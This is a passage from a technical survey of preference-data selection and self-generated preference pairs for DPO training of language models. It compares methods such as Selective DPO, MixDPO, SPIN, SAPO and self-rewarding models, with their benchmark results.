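| Pair | Judge's rating gap | Margin of a held-out model | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right sum preferred to wrong sum | 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| Plain answer preferred to one full of emojis | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Good summary preferred to a slightly longer one | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Rambling answer preferred to a correct short one | 0.2 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

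Keeping the half of the pairs with the largest rating gaps selects the sum and the emoji pair, while keeping the half with the lowest validation loss selects the emoji pair and the summary. The sum is the easiest of the four pairs by the judge's ratings, but the held-out model scores its two answers about the same.

### Selective DPO

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that pairs beyond a model's capacity make DPO worse, even when the labels are right. They first tested whether difficulty was stable. For each of 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs, with four models and varying training data, the models learned the pairs in much the same order. Recording this step for a whole data set would mean evaluating every pair after every step, so they used validation loss as a substitute.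 Its correlation with the recorded step was about 0.93 for each model.

Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a model on each with DPO. Repeat with two new splits, for six models in all.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Discard the pairs with the highest losses and run DPO from the SFT model on the rest, easiest first.

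On UltraFeedback they discarded half of the pairs. The results, in per cent, were as follows:

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |

These are large gains for a change to the data alone, but the DPO figures come from an earlier paper, and the comparison lacks a model trained on a random half of the data. The raw win rate also rose more than the length-controlled one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Six runs on half the data require as much training as three full epochs, so the whole procedure takes about 3.5 times as much training as a single epoch of plain DPO.

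Presenting examples from easy to hard, known as curriculum learning, contributed little here. Models did about equally well when they saw the easy pairs in random order, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

Wrong labels could also explain why performance drops when training reaches difficult pairs. Gao and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, and performance still dropped. This suggests that most of those labels were right, but many could still have been wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong. A loss that allows for wrong labels was also hardly better than plain DPO (15.2% against 15.1% on Mistral-7B), which is further evidence against this explanation.

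The evidence on model size supports the capacity explanation more directly. With Qwen 2.5 models on a smaller data set, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Training a 7B model using a 3B model's ranking gave somewhat worse results than using the 7B model's own ranking.

Many of the difficult pairs that the filter removed involved mathematics, and Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K fell to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after plain DPO and 40.7% before any preference training. Part of the drop came from formatting, since the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring program did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

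### Influence on a validation set

Influence is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it concerns the effect of training on a pair. A small step of size $\eta$ on pair $d$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$, where $\ell$ is the pair's DPO loss. To a first approximation, the step lowers the validation loss by $\eta$ times

$$I(d) = \big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)\big\rangle$$

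Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the pairs with the highest influence were not the best for training. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and computed each pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs. They then continued training on the third of the pairs with the lowest, middle or highest influence, and measured the loss on 300 further pairs.

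Low-influence pairs raised the test loss. High-influence pairs lowered it at first and then raised it, although the average margin on the test pairs kept growing. Only the middle third of pairs, ranked by influence, lowered the loss steadily.

The loss can rise while the average margin grows, even with only two pairs. If both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5 and the average loss to 0.66, because the first pair's loss falls by only 0.31 while the second's rises by 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-influence pairs make the model overfit to a narrow set of preferences, which a developer who watches only the average margin would miss.

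Computing exact influence is too slow for ordinary use. Scoring the 5,000 pairs with the 1B model took about ten hours on one H100 GPU. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two faster scores that correlate with it. The first, LossDiff, is the pair's loss under a model trained briefly on the training data, minus its loss under one trained on the validation data. The second is the implicit-reward margin (IRM) under the first model. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps only the pairs in the middle range of both scores, then trains the policy again on those pairs. Computing the scores took five minutes, excluding the time to train the two models.

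The table gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that each trained model won against its SFT starting point. Every filter kept 64% of the pairs.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random subset | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| LossDiff-IRM | 87.1 | 71.5 |

Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the value of a pair depends on the model. GPT-4 scores helped Llama but not Qwen, and the pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Yet selecting pairs with a reward model, which does not depend on the policy, still achieved most of the gain for both models. A stricter test would train each model on the pairs selected for the other. Gao and colleagues came close to this in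 their experiment with the 3B ranking, and found only a modest penalty.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to fit a model to individual users, selecting pairs whose DPO update should raise a score for the user's preferred style. If the gradients for different responses are nearly perpendicular and equally long, the expected gain at the start of training is proportional to the difference between the two responses' scores, so selecting by gradient reduces to selecting by reward gap. But the calculation treats each prompt separately, so it omits the effect on other prompts that influence is meant to capture.

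### Reward gap relative to distance

Two responses with a large reward gap may also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score that penalises such differences, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, $e$ is the edit distance in tokens and $p$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses under the reference model. A high value means that the responses are alike except in something that affects the reward model's score.

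In the invented examples, suppose the two sums differ by 6 edits and by 4 in log-probability. With a gap of 3.0, their DCRM is 0.041. If the emoji pair has a gap of 2.0 and differs by 150 edits and by 60 in log-probability, its DCRM is 0.0018. The pair of sums has a DCRM more than 20 times higher, although a filter on validation loss would discard it.

Huang and Goyal tested the score on data sets built from the same prompts in different ways. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 14.2%. Training on pairs of its own responses, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of five, raised this to 22.8%. Pairs with one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B, again labelled by the reward model, gave 20.0%. When the Gemma response was always the preferred one, the win rate fell to 10.3%, below the starting point. The trained model had learned stylistic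 differences between the two sources, such as Gemma's more frequent emojis. Curci and colleagues found the same weakness in fixed pairs of models.

Across many such data sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement from training. The log-probability difference alone had a correlation of −0.55, so the full formula predicted results only slightly better. These correlations compare whole data sets, so they don't show whether DCRM can identify the best pairs within one. Huang and Goyal tested this by choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from each prompt's existing responses, and they report improvements in every setting they tried.

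The score is biased toward short responses, since two 20-token answers can't be more than 20 edits apart. It is also biased toward pairs of near-identical responses, on which DPO is more prone to likelihood displacement.

### Keeping the difficult pairs with a different loss

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, object to throwing difficult pairs away. When two responses have nearly equal ratings, the comparison says little, but the preferred response may still be worth imitating. Their method, MixDPO, measures difficulty by the rating gap that comes with the data. It sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and applies

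$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) & \text{if the gap is at least } \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{if the gap is below } \tau \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. The lower line is the ordinary SFT loss, which ignores the rejected response. Because of the sorting, training consists of a DPO stage followed by a short SFT stage. On UltraFeedback, with $\tau = 0.5$, the SFT stage covers 7,387 pairs, or about 12% of the data. The scoring costs nothing, because the ratings already exist.

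The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Training | Length-controlled | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 |
| MixDPO, τ = 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, τ = 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, τ = 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

MixDPO also did best on Mistral-7B, with a length-controlled win rate of 7.7%, compared with 5.1% for DPO. It preserved mathematical ability better than Selective DPO, scoring 38.5% on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, compared with 28.5%. But on Arena-Hard it did worse than plain DPO with Llama-3-8B (16.6% against 20.4%) and about the same with Mistral-7B.

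Selective DPO does much worse in Pang and colleagues' experiments than in Gao and colleagues' own. On Llama-3-8B, its raw win rate is far above DPO's but its length-controlled win rate is slightly lower, which suggests that longer answers account for much of its advantage. The two groups used different judges, and Pang and colleagues may not have found good settings for Selective DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report a length-controlled win rate of 3.3% for Selective DPO and 19.5% for DPO. The size of this gap suggests that the Selective DPO run failed, which would make the comparison unfair.

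MixDPO's gains are fragile. Raising $\tau$ to 1.5 extends the SFT stage to about half of the pairs and removes the whole improvement. When Pang and colleagues swapped the most difficult tenth of the data with the next most difficult tenth, so that the SFT stage received pairs with slightly larger gaps, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 8.7%, below plain DPO. Measuring difficulty by a reward model's gap or by the distance between text embeddings gave 7.1% and 8.8%, also below plain DPO. Each setting was run only once, so it's hard to know how much of the original gain a repeat run would reproduce.

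### Whether the disagreement is about the data or the loss

Gao et al. and Pang et al. agree that DPO on difficult pairs does harm. Pang et al. trained models on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of rating gap, and results worsened as the gap narrowed. They then compared using the same small-gap pairs for DPO, not training on them, and using them for SFT. SFT gave the best length-controlled win rate. The dispute over these pairs is therefore about which loss to use on them.

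It is less clear that the choice of pairs helped. A short SFT stage may improve the length-controlled win rate whichever responses it uses, by restraining the long answers that DPO encourages. The experiments lack a control with an SFT stage on the same number of easy pairs. Swapping the tenths provides a partial control, and the poor result favours Pang and colleagues' view that the most difficult pairs belong in the SFT stage. But neighbouring tenths have similar rating gaps, so such a large effect from swapping them could also be noise.

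The two groups also measure difficulty differently. Gao and colleagues drop half of the data based on validation loss, while Pang and colleagues choose 12% of the data by rating gap. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, the reward gaps at the three levels overlapped heavily. Pang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that the half Gao and colleagues drop would be useful under SFT.

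Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, disagree with Gao and colleagues about the data. Both use the ordinary DPO loss, but Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit-reward margins. They argue that these pairs have a larger gradient weight and so produce stronger updates. The argument has two weaknesses. The margins come from another model that has already been through preference training, while the policy being trained starts with the same weight on every pair. The weight is also largest for strongly negative margins, which wrong labels often produce.

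The method nevertheless performed slightly better in experiments. Starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, Qi and colleagues trained on four data sets. The length-controlled win rate averaged 19.2% with their selection, 18.1% with a random tenth of the data and 18.3% with all of it. The advantage of about one point over random selection is much smaller than the gains Gao and colleagues report over plain DPO.

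Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed access to the true reward to remove one source of confusion. Pairs with larger reward gaps gave better results, particularly for smaller models, and training on the easiest 20% often matched training on the full data set. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached a similar conclusion from the statistics of the Bradley-Terry model.

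*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) scores each pair by how far the policy's current implicit margin falls short of the reward model's gap, which favours pairs with a clear difference that the policy has not yet learned. *Less is More* (2025) instead selects pairs for which both the reward gap and the implicit margin are large.

Whether to favor large or small margins may depend on which model computes them. A large margin under a model that wasn't trained on the pair suggests that the preference is learnable, while a small margin under the current policy suggests that the policy can still learn from the pair. A good pair could have both, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' preference for the middle range. But no experiment has yet tested combinations of the two measures on the same data, and the explanation doesn't account for Qi and colleagues'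 result, because their margins came from a separate model.

### Testing a difficulty filter

The score that takes the least compute is a good starting point. Many data sets come with ratings, and a reward model needs only one pass over the responses. Validation loss makes more sense when a developer will reuse the ranking for several runs, since the six extra models only need to be trained once.

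The next step is to read a few dozen pairs from each end of the ranking. Gao and colleagues print the three easiest and three most difficult pairs from one data set. In the easiest, the rejected responses are full of giggling and emojis, so a model could learn to tell them from the chosen responses by style alone. Two of the most difficult pairs are mislabeled, with a rambling answer marked as better than a short, correct one, so it would be better to relabel them than to filter them out.

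The most informative comparison for a filtered subset is a random subset of the same size. Training on fewer pairs changes the number of updates and the risk of overfitting, and either change can improve results by itself. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training on a random tenth of the data scored within 0.2 points of training on the full set on average, so matching the full set with a tenth of the data is weak evidence for a selection rule. Both subsets should get the same number of training steps and the same amount of tuning, and repeating the random draw a few times will show how much results vary by chance.

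*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared active selection with random selection for pairs that the policy generates during training. The active selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection and made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did help when Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the reward models. Some runs with random selection collapsed there, which lowered the average score on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, while active selection left the score unchanged. Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

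Their results also show that win rates alone are not enough to evaluate a policy. With a weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons even though their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points.

A final check is to compare the pairs the filter keeps with those it removes, by topic, language and source. If mathematics makes up 10% of the pairs and a filter drops half of the data but 80% of the mathematics, its share falls to 4%. Tasks in less common languages are also at risk of removal. For example, some of the pairs that Gao and colleagues found close to a 7B model's limit required translation from Japanese into Filipino. If the data include who made each judgement, the same check should cover groups of annotators. A minority whose preferences differ from the majority's will tend to produce pairs with high validation loss, because the models that score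 them have learned mostly from the majority. Setting a separate threshold for each topic or group keeps its share of the data constant, but admits some pairs that a single threshold would have dropped.

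## Generating the preference pairs with the model being trained

Filtering can only select from existing pairs. If most of the preferred responses in a data set are worse than what the policy can now write, the developer needs new ones, and the policy is a convenient source. Its responses also contain its current mistakes, while the rejected responses in an older data set may contain mistakes it no longer makes.

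DPO requires a label for which of two responses is better, and this label is harder to get than the responses themselves. Methods differ in where they get it. Some take a good response from an SFT data set and assume that it is better than whatever the policy generates. Others have the policy judge its own samples, or send the samples to an outside judge such as a reward model.

Researchers call responses sampled from the current policy on-policy data. Everything else is off-policy, including responses from a slightly older copy of the policy.

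### SPIN: a given response against the model's own

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and use its training data a second time. Each round of their method, SPIN, has three steps:

1. Sample a response from the current model for every prompt.
2. Pair it with the data set's response, which always counts as preferred.
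3. Train with the DPO loss, using the current model as the reference. The result is the current model for the next round.

The training signal vanishes once the current model generates responses with the same probabilities as the data set. The preferred and rejected responses then come from the same distribution, so any new policy gives both the same average implicit reward, and its average margin is zero. Because $-\log\sigma(u)$ is convex, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, which is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. The current model already has this loss because all its margins are zero, so no other policy can improve on it.

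For a model that has not yet reached that point, Chen and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is Pan and colleagues' general formula for DPO, with the data set on the preferred side and the current model on the rejected side. If $\beta$ is 1, one round reaches the data distribution. If $\beta$ is 5, one round removes a fifth of each error in log-probability. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula overshoots, and a response half as likely as it should be would become 512 times too likely, before rescaling. Repeated rounds, each trained to its minimum, converge only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, so their runs must have stayed well short of the minimum.

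The given responses therefore limit how good the model can become, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiments they used responses from OpenAI's models, although they describe the target as human data. They started from a version of Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on the same collection. Over four rounds, its average score on the six tests of knowledge and reasoning in the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Another epoch of SFT on the starting model lowered the average to 57.23, while DPO on 62,000 pairs with GPT-4 labels raised it to 61.31.

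The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, as the theory predicts. But Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 in the last, which would also have slowed training. Ordinary DPO on the GPT-4 pairs then added 0.89 points, so the model itself could still improve.

In SPIN, a consistent difference in style between the two sources of answers predicts which answer is labelled as preferred. The fixed pairs of models that Curci and colleagues studied have the same weakness. In one SPIN example, the data set's answer to a question about the English town of Horsham is a disclaimer about lacking current economic data. After three rounds of training, the model's answer opens with the same disclaimer and then gives precise growth forecasts.

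### SAPO: rewriting a segment of a good response

SPIN generates a full set of responses before each round, and they go out of date as training proceeds. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, generate rejected responses throughout training instead, and rewrite only part of each good response. Their method, SAPO, keeps a second copy of the policy whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's recent ones. Each training step works as follows:

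1. Take a batch of prompts with good responses. Cut each response at a random point into a beginning A, a middle segment B of fixed length and a remainder C.
2. Give the prompt and A to the averaged model, which writes a replacement B′.
3. Store the original response as preferred and A + B′ + C as rejected. The buffer holds 2,000 pairs, and when it is full, each new pair pushes out the oldest.
4. Draw a batch from the buffer, favouring pairs that training has used less often. Update the policy with the DPO loss or with ORPO, a loss that combines SFT with a comparison of the two responses and needs no reference model.
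5. After every second step, update the average by $\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$, with $\alpha = 0.5$.

A short example, adapted from one by Yin and colleagues, has the prompt "Explain the role of ATP in cells":

| Segment | Text |
|---|---|
| A | ATP is a small molecule that carries energy. |
| B | Splitting it releases energy, which the cell uses to do work. |
| C | The cell then rebuilds the ATP with energy from food. |
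| B′ | The cell turns to it only when other sources run out. |

The preferred response is A + B + C. The rejected response reads: "ATP is a small molecule that carries energy. The cell turns to it only when other sources run out. The cell then rebuilds the ATP with energy from food." Only the second sentence is wrong, so the pair isolates a specific mistake.

Both responses begin with A, so its probability cancels in the margin. The rest of the difference between their log-probabilities is

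$$\big[\log\pi(B\mid x,A)-\log\pi(B'\mid x,A)\big]+\big[\log\pi(C\mid x,A,B)-\log\pi(C\mid x,A,B')\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two middle segments. The second compares how well the shared ending, C, follows each of them, so C affects training even though its words are identical in both responses. This can teach the model that the ending fits the correct explanation better. It can also teach the model to spot an awkward join, since B′ may break off mid-sentence.

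The pseudo-code gives the averaged model both A and B, but the text gives it only A. Implementations should follow the text, because a model given both would continue from B instead of replacing it.

### How SAPO performed

The tests used Distilabel-Capybara, a set of about 7,600 conversations with several turns. DPO trained on both responses in each pair, whereas SPIN and SAPO used only the preferred one. These are the results with the DPO loss:

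| Model and training | Leaderboard average | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 62.12 | 41.43 | 6.80 | 7.22 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 63.26 | 45.50 | 7.04 | 8.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPIN | 64.38 | 45.90 | 7.32 | 10.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, SAPO | 65.21 | 48.28 | 7.38 | 9.73 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 63.92 | 35.35 | 7.06 | 5.47 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 63.63 | 35.33 | 7.18 | 5.41 |
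| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 64.57 | 38.65 | 7.00 | 4.15 |
| Mistral-7B, SAPO | 64.68 | 44.60 | 7.38 | 11.20 |

The paper lists the Llama SFT model's leaderboard average as 63.95, but the model's six scores average 62.12. The printed figure wrongly suggests that DPO made the model worse, when it raised the average by 1.1 points.

SAPO did best on most of these measures, but SPIN led on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama. Some of SAPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral came from shortening the starting model's overlong answers, from an average of 8,193 characters to 2,789. The length-controlled win rate doubled, while the raw win rate fell from 21.9% to 15.1%.

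Much of SAPO's improvement on Llama may have come from updating the reference model. In the runs above, SAPO also updated its reference from the moving average. With a fixed reference, its leaderboard average was 64.45, almost the same as SPIN's, and its IFEval score was 44.34, below plain DPO's. Yin and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

They tested the other parts of the method with the ORPO loss on Llama-3-8B:

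| Version | Leaderboard average | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAPO | 67.36 | 50.39 | 7.45 |
| Whole responses instead of segments | 67.18 | 52.00 | 7.32 |
| On-policy sampling | 65.97 | 36.73 | 7.49 |

Rewriting whole responses slightly raised IFEval and lowered the other two scores, also slightly, so the main advantage of segments may be that they are faster to generate. On-policy sampling had a much larger effect on IFEval, although MT-Bench rose a little. Yin and colleagues conclude that samples from a rapidly changing policy make training unstable.

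### Models that judge their own responses

SPIN and SAPO can't teach a model to write better responses than those in the data set. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to remove this ceiling by having the model supply both responses and the label. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging. Each later round had four steps:

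1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores are averaged. The judging instructions add a point for each of five criteria, from basic relevance to expert quality.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

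Over two rounds of DPO, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also became slightly better at judging responses, agreeing with human rankings on 78.7% of pairs before DPO and 81.7% after the second round. The judging examples had helped far more, since a model trained without them agreed on only 65.1%. Agreement also depended on the wording of the instructions, and that model's fell to 26.6% when they used a multiple-choice scale instead of added points.

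Despite its name, the procedure relies partly on outside judgments. The examples used to teach the model to judge came from human rankings, and Claude 2 compared checkpoints on validation prompts to decide when to stop training. The gains were uneven, with little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and the model's GSM8K score fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

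*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the simplest case theoretically, replacing the judge with the model's own log-probability for a response. Training then aims to double the existing difference in log-probability between two responses. If the fit is exact, each round squares the odds between them, so odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1. The model becomes more confident in the answers it already favoured, which helps if those tend to be right but also reduces variety. A judge that reads the responses and reasons about them can add information that the log-probability lacks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Yuan and colleagues' method.

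### Rubrics and pre-training text

A model that judges its own answer may miss an error for the same reason that it made it. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, address this by giving the model more information when it judges than when it answers. Their system, POP, works as follows:

1. Sample a document from a pre-training corpus, such as a medical article. The model writes a question based on it, along with a reference answer.
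2. The model answers the question 32 times without seeing the document.
3. With the document, the reference answer and a selection of the candidates in front of it, the model writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria. Where possible, each criterion includes a correct answer from the document.
4. The model gives each candidate 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The score is the weighted average.
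5. The best and worst candidates form a pair for DPO. The system drops pairs with equal scores and pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words.

For example, a rubric might give a weight of 4 to naming the right enzymes and 3 to describing a workable experiment. An answer that earns 2 points on the first criterion and 1 on the second scores (4 × 2 + 3 × 1) / 7 = 1.57.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version separately for each kind of task:

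| Benchmark | Base model | Base, POP | Instruct model | Instruct, POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 questions | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| IFEval | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

The gains are small but consistent. SFT on the reference answers scored slightly higher on IFEval with the base model (37.5) and lower everywhere else.

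The preference labels were more accurate than the scores used to produce them. For the medical questions, the model's ranking of all its candidates had a correlation of only 0.34 with GPT-4o-mini's ranking. Yet the order of the best and worst candidates matched GPT-4o-mini's in 85.1% of cases, counting ties as matches. Training on these best-worst pairs gave better results than training on random pairs of candidates with different scores.

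Removing the document reduced agreement on the extremes only to 82.0%. In a separate test, where GPT-4o-mini applied rubrics that medical experts had written for HealthBench, agreement was 79.1%, so about one pair in five had the wrong label. POP also ran for only one round of DPO, so these results don't show whether its labels would remain useful as the policy changed.

### Outside judges: iterative and online DPO

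In iterative DPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a large set, a reward model or another judge ranks them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs before the next round begins. An outside judge doesn't share all of the policy's mistakes. Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch, so the policy generates new responses at every training step. This keeps the data closer to the current policy, but each update has to wait for generation and judging.

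In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compare several iterative methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The judge was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that compares two responses at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average response length in characters in brackets. The starting model scored 17.1%, with an average length of 1,676.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
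|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 (1,723) | 24.2 (2,028) | 22.3 (2,189) |
| SPPO | 24.8 (1,855) | 26.9 (2,019) | 28.5 (2,163) |
| RSPO | 23.2 (1,763) | 27.9 (1,992) | 35.4 (2,286) |

Almost all of the improvement from iterative DPO came in the first round. SPPO uses the same kind of data with a different loss. For a response $y$ sampled from the current policy $\pi_t$, it minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right)\right]^2$$

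where $P(y\succ\pi_t)$ is the judge's estimate of how often $y$ beats other responses from the current policy and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons should gain $0.2\,\eta$ in log-probability, while one that wins half of them should stay where it is. Unlike DPO, this loss fixes a target for each response separately.

RSPO adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty matters over many rounds because methods such as SPIN and SPPO use the latest model as the new reference each time, so nothing ties the policy to its starting point. For the objective behind DPO, the effect is easy to calculate. If the reward $r$ stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $T$ rounds is

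$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In three rounds with $\beta = 0.1$, the model can move as far from the original as in one round with $\beta = 0.033$. A judge that is reliable only on responses like the original model's will become less reliable as the model's responses change.

The gain from RSPO in the third round fits this explanation, but Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty and ran SPPO with its default settings. For Mistral, they combined KL divergences in both directions. The improvement over SPPO was smaller with Llama-3-8B, from 38.8% to 43.7%, and smaller still with Gemma-2-2B, from 50.5% to 51.8%. Using a much larger judge, with 8 billion parameters, raised RSPO's result on Llama by just 0.44 points.

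### On-policy and off-policy data

Yin and colleagues found that on-policy sampling did harm, which conflicts with several other experiments. When Huang and Goyal trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, pairs of its own responses worked better than pairs from two other models. Huang and colleagues replaced the policy's answers in POP with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and DPO then produced a worse policy. However, SFT on the best of the GPT-4o-mini answers gave slightly better results than POP. Huang and colleagues suspect that DPO works poorly with off-policy responses.

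These experiments vary different things. POP compares pairs in which both responses come from the policy with pairs from another model. SAPO always takes the preferred response from the data set, so on-policy sampling changes only the rejected response. SAPO's off-policy samples are also very recent. With the published settings, the moving average lags the policy by only about two training steps just after an update, and the buffer holds about a quarter of an epoch's pairs. SAPO's result therefore favours slightly old samples from the same model over new ones, but doesn't support using another model's responses.

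The comparison also changed two things at once, the moving average and the buffer. Since the average lags so little, the buffer probably mattered more. It mixes pairs from different stages of training and lets the policy train on a pair more than once. The 14-point fall on IFEval while MT-Bench improves could also come from one bad run.

Pan and colleagues' argument gives another reason why fresh samples might be less useful on the rejected side alone. They argue that while the margins are near zero and all pairs have about the same weight, freshly generated rejected responses add noise to the DPO gradient but no consistent direction. Samples from an older policy do add a direction, because training on them pushes the policy away from what it used to write. This argument is only suggestive for SAPO, which was tested with ORPO and whose rejected responses also contain text from the data set.

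When a judge ranks two fresh samples, by contrast, the label depends on their quality and the gradient has a useful direction. On-policy data therefore make most sense with a reliable judge. Even with a reliable judge they are not always necessary, because the delta-learning experiments improved a model using pairs of responses from other models. Settling the question would require comparing fresh responses, slightly old ones and ones from other models under the same loss and judge, which no experiment covered here does.

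### What goes wrong over repeated rounds

A judge that inflates every score equally does little harm, because DPO uses only the order of the scores. POP's self-scores were higher than GPT-4o-mini's under the same rubric for 56% of responses and lower for 23%. But most of this inflation affected responses that already had high scores, so many candidates end up near the maximum, where the scores no longer distinguish the best one. Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem with their judging examples and discarded some because so many had a score of 4.

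Bias towards particular features is worse, because each round trains the policy to produce more of them. Length is the clearest example. The average response of Yuan and colleagues' model grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552, while its raw win rate doubled. They acknowledge that length may account for part of the improvement, although they also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. Using an outside judge doesn't remove the problem. The third round of iterative DPO in the table above used one, and it made responses longer and lowered the length-controlled win rate. Even SPIN, which has no judge, produced responses almost twice as long as the SFT model's when it trained Llama with the DPO loss.

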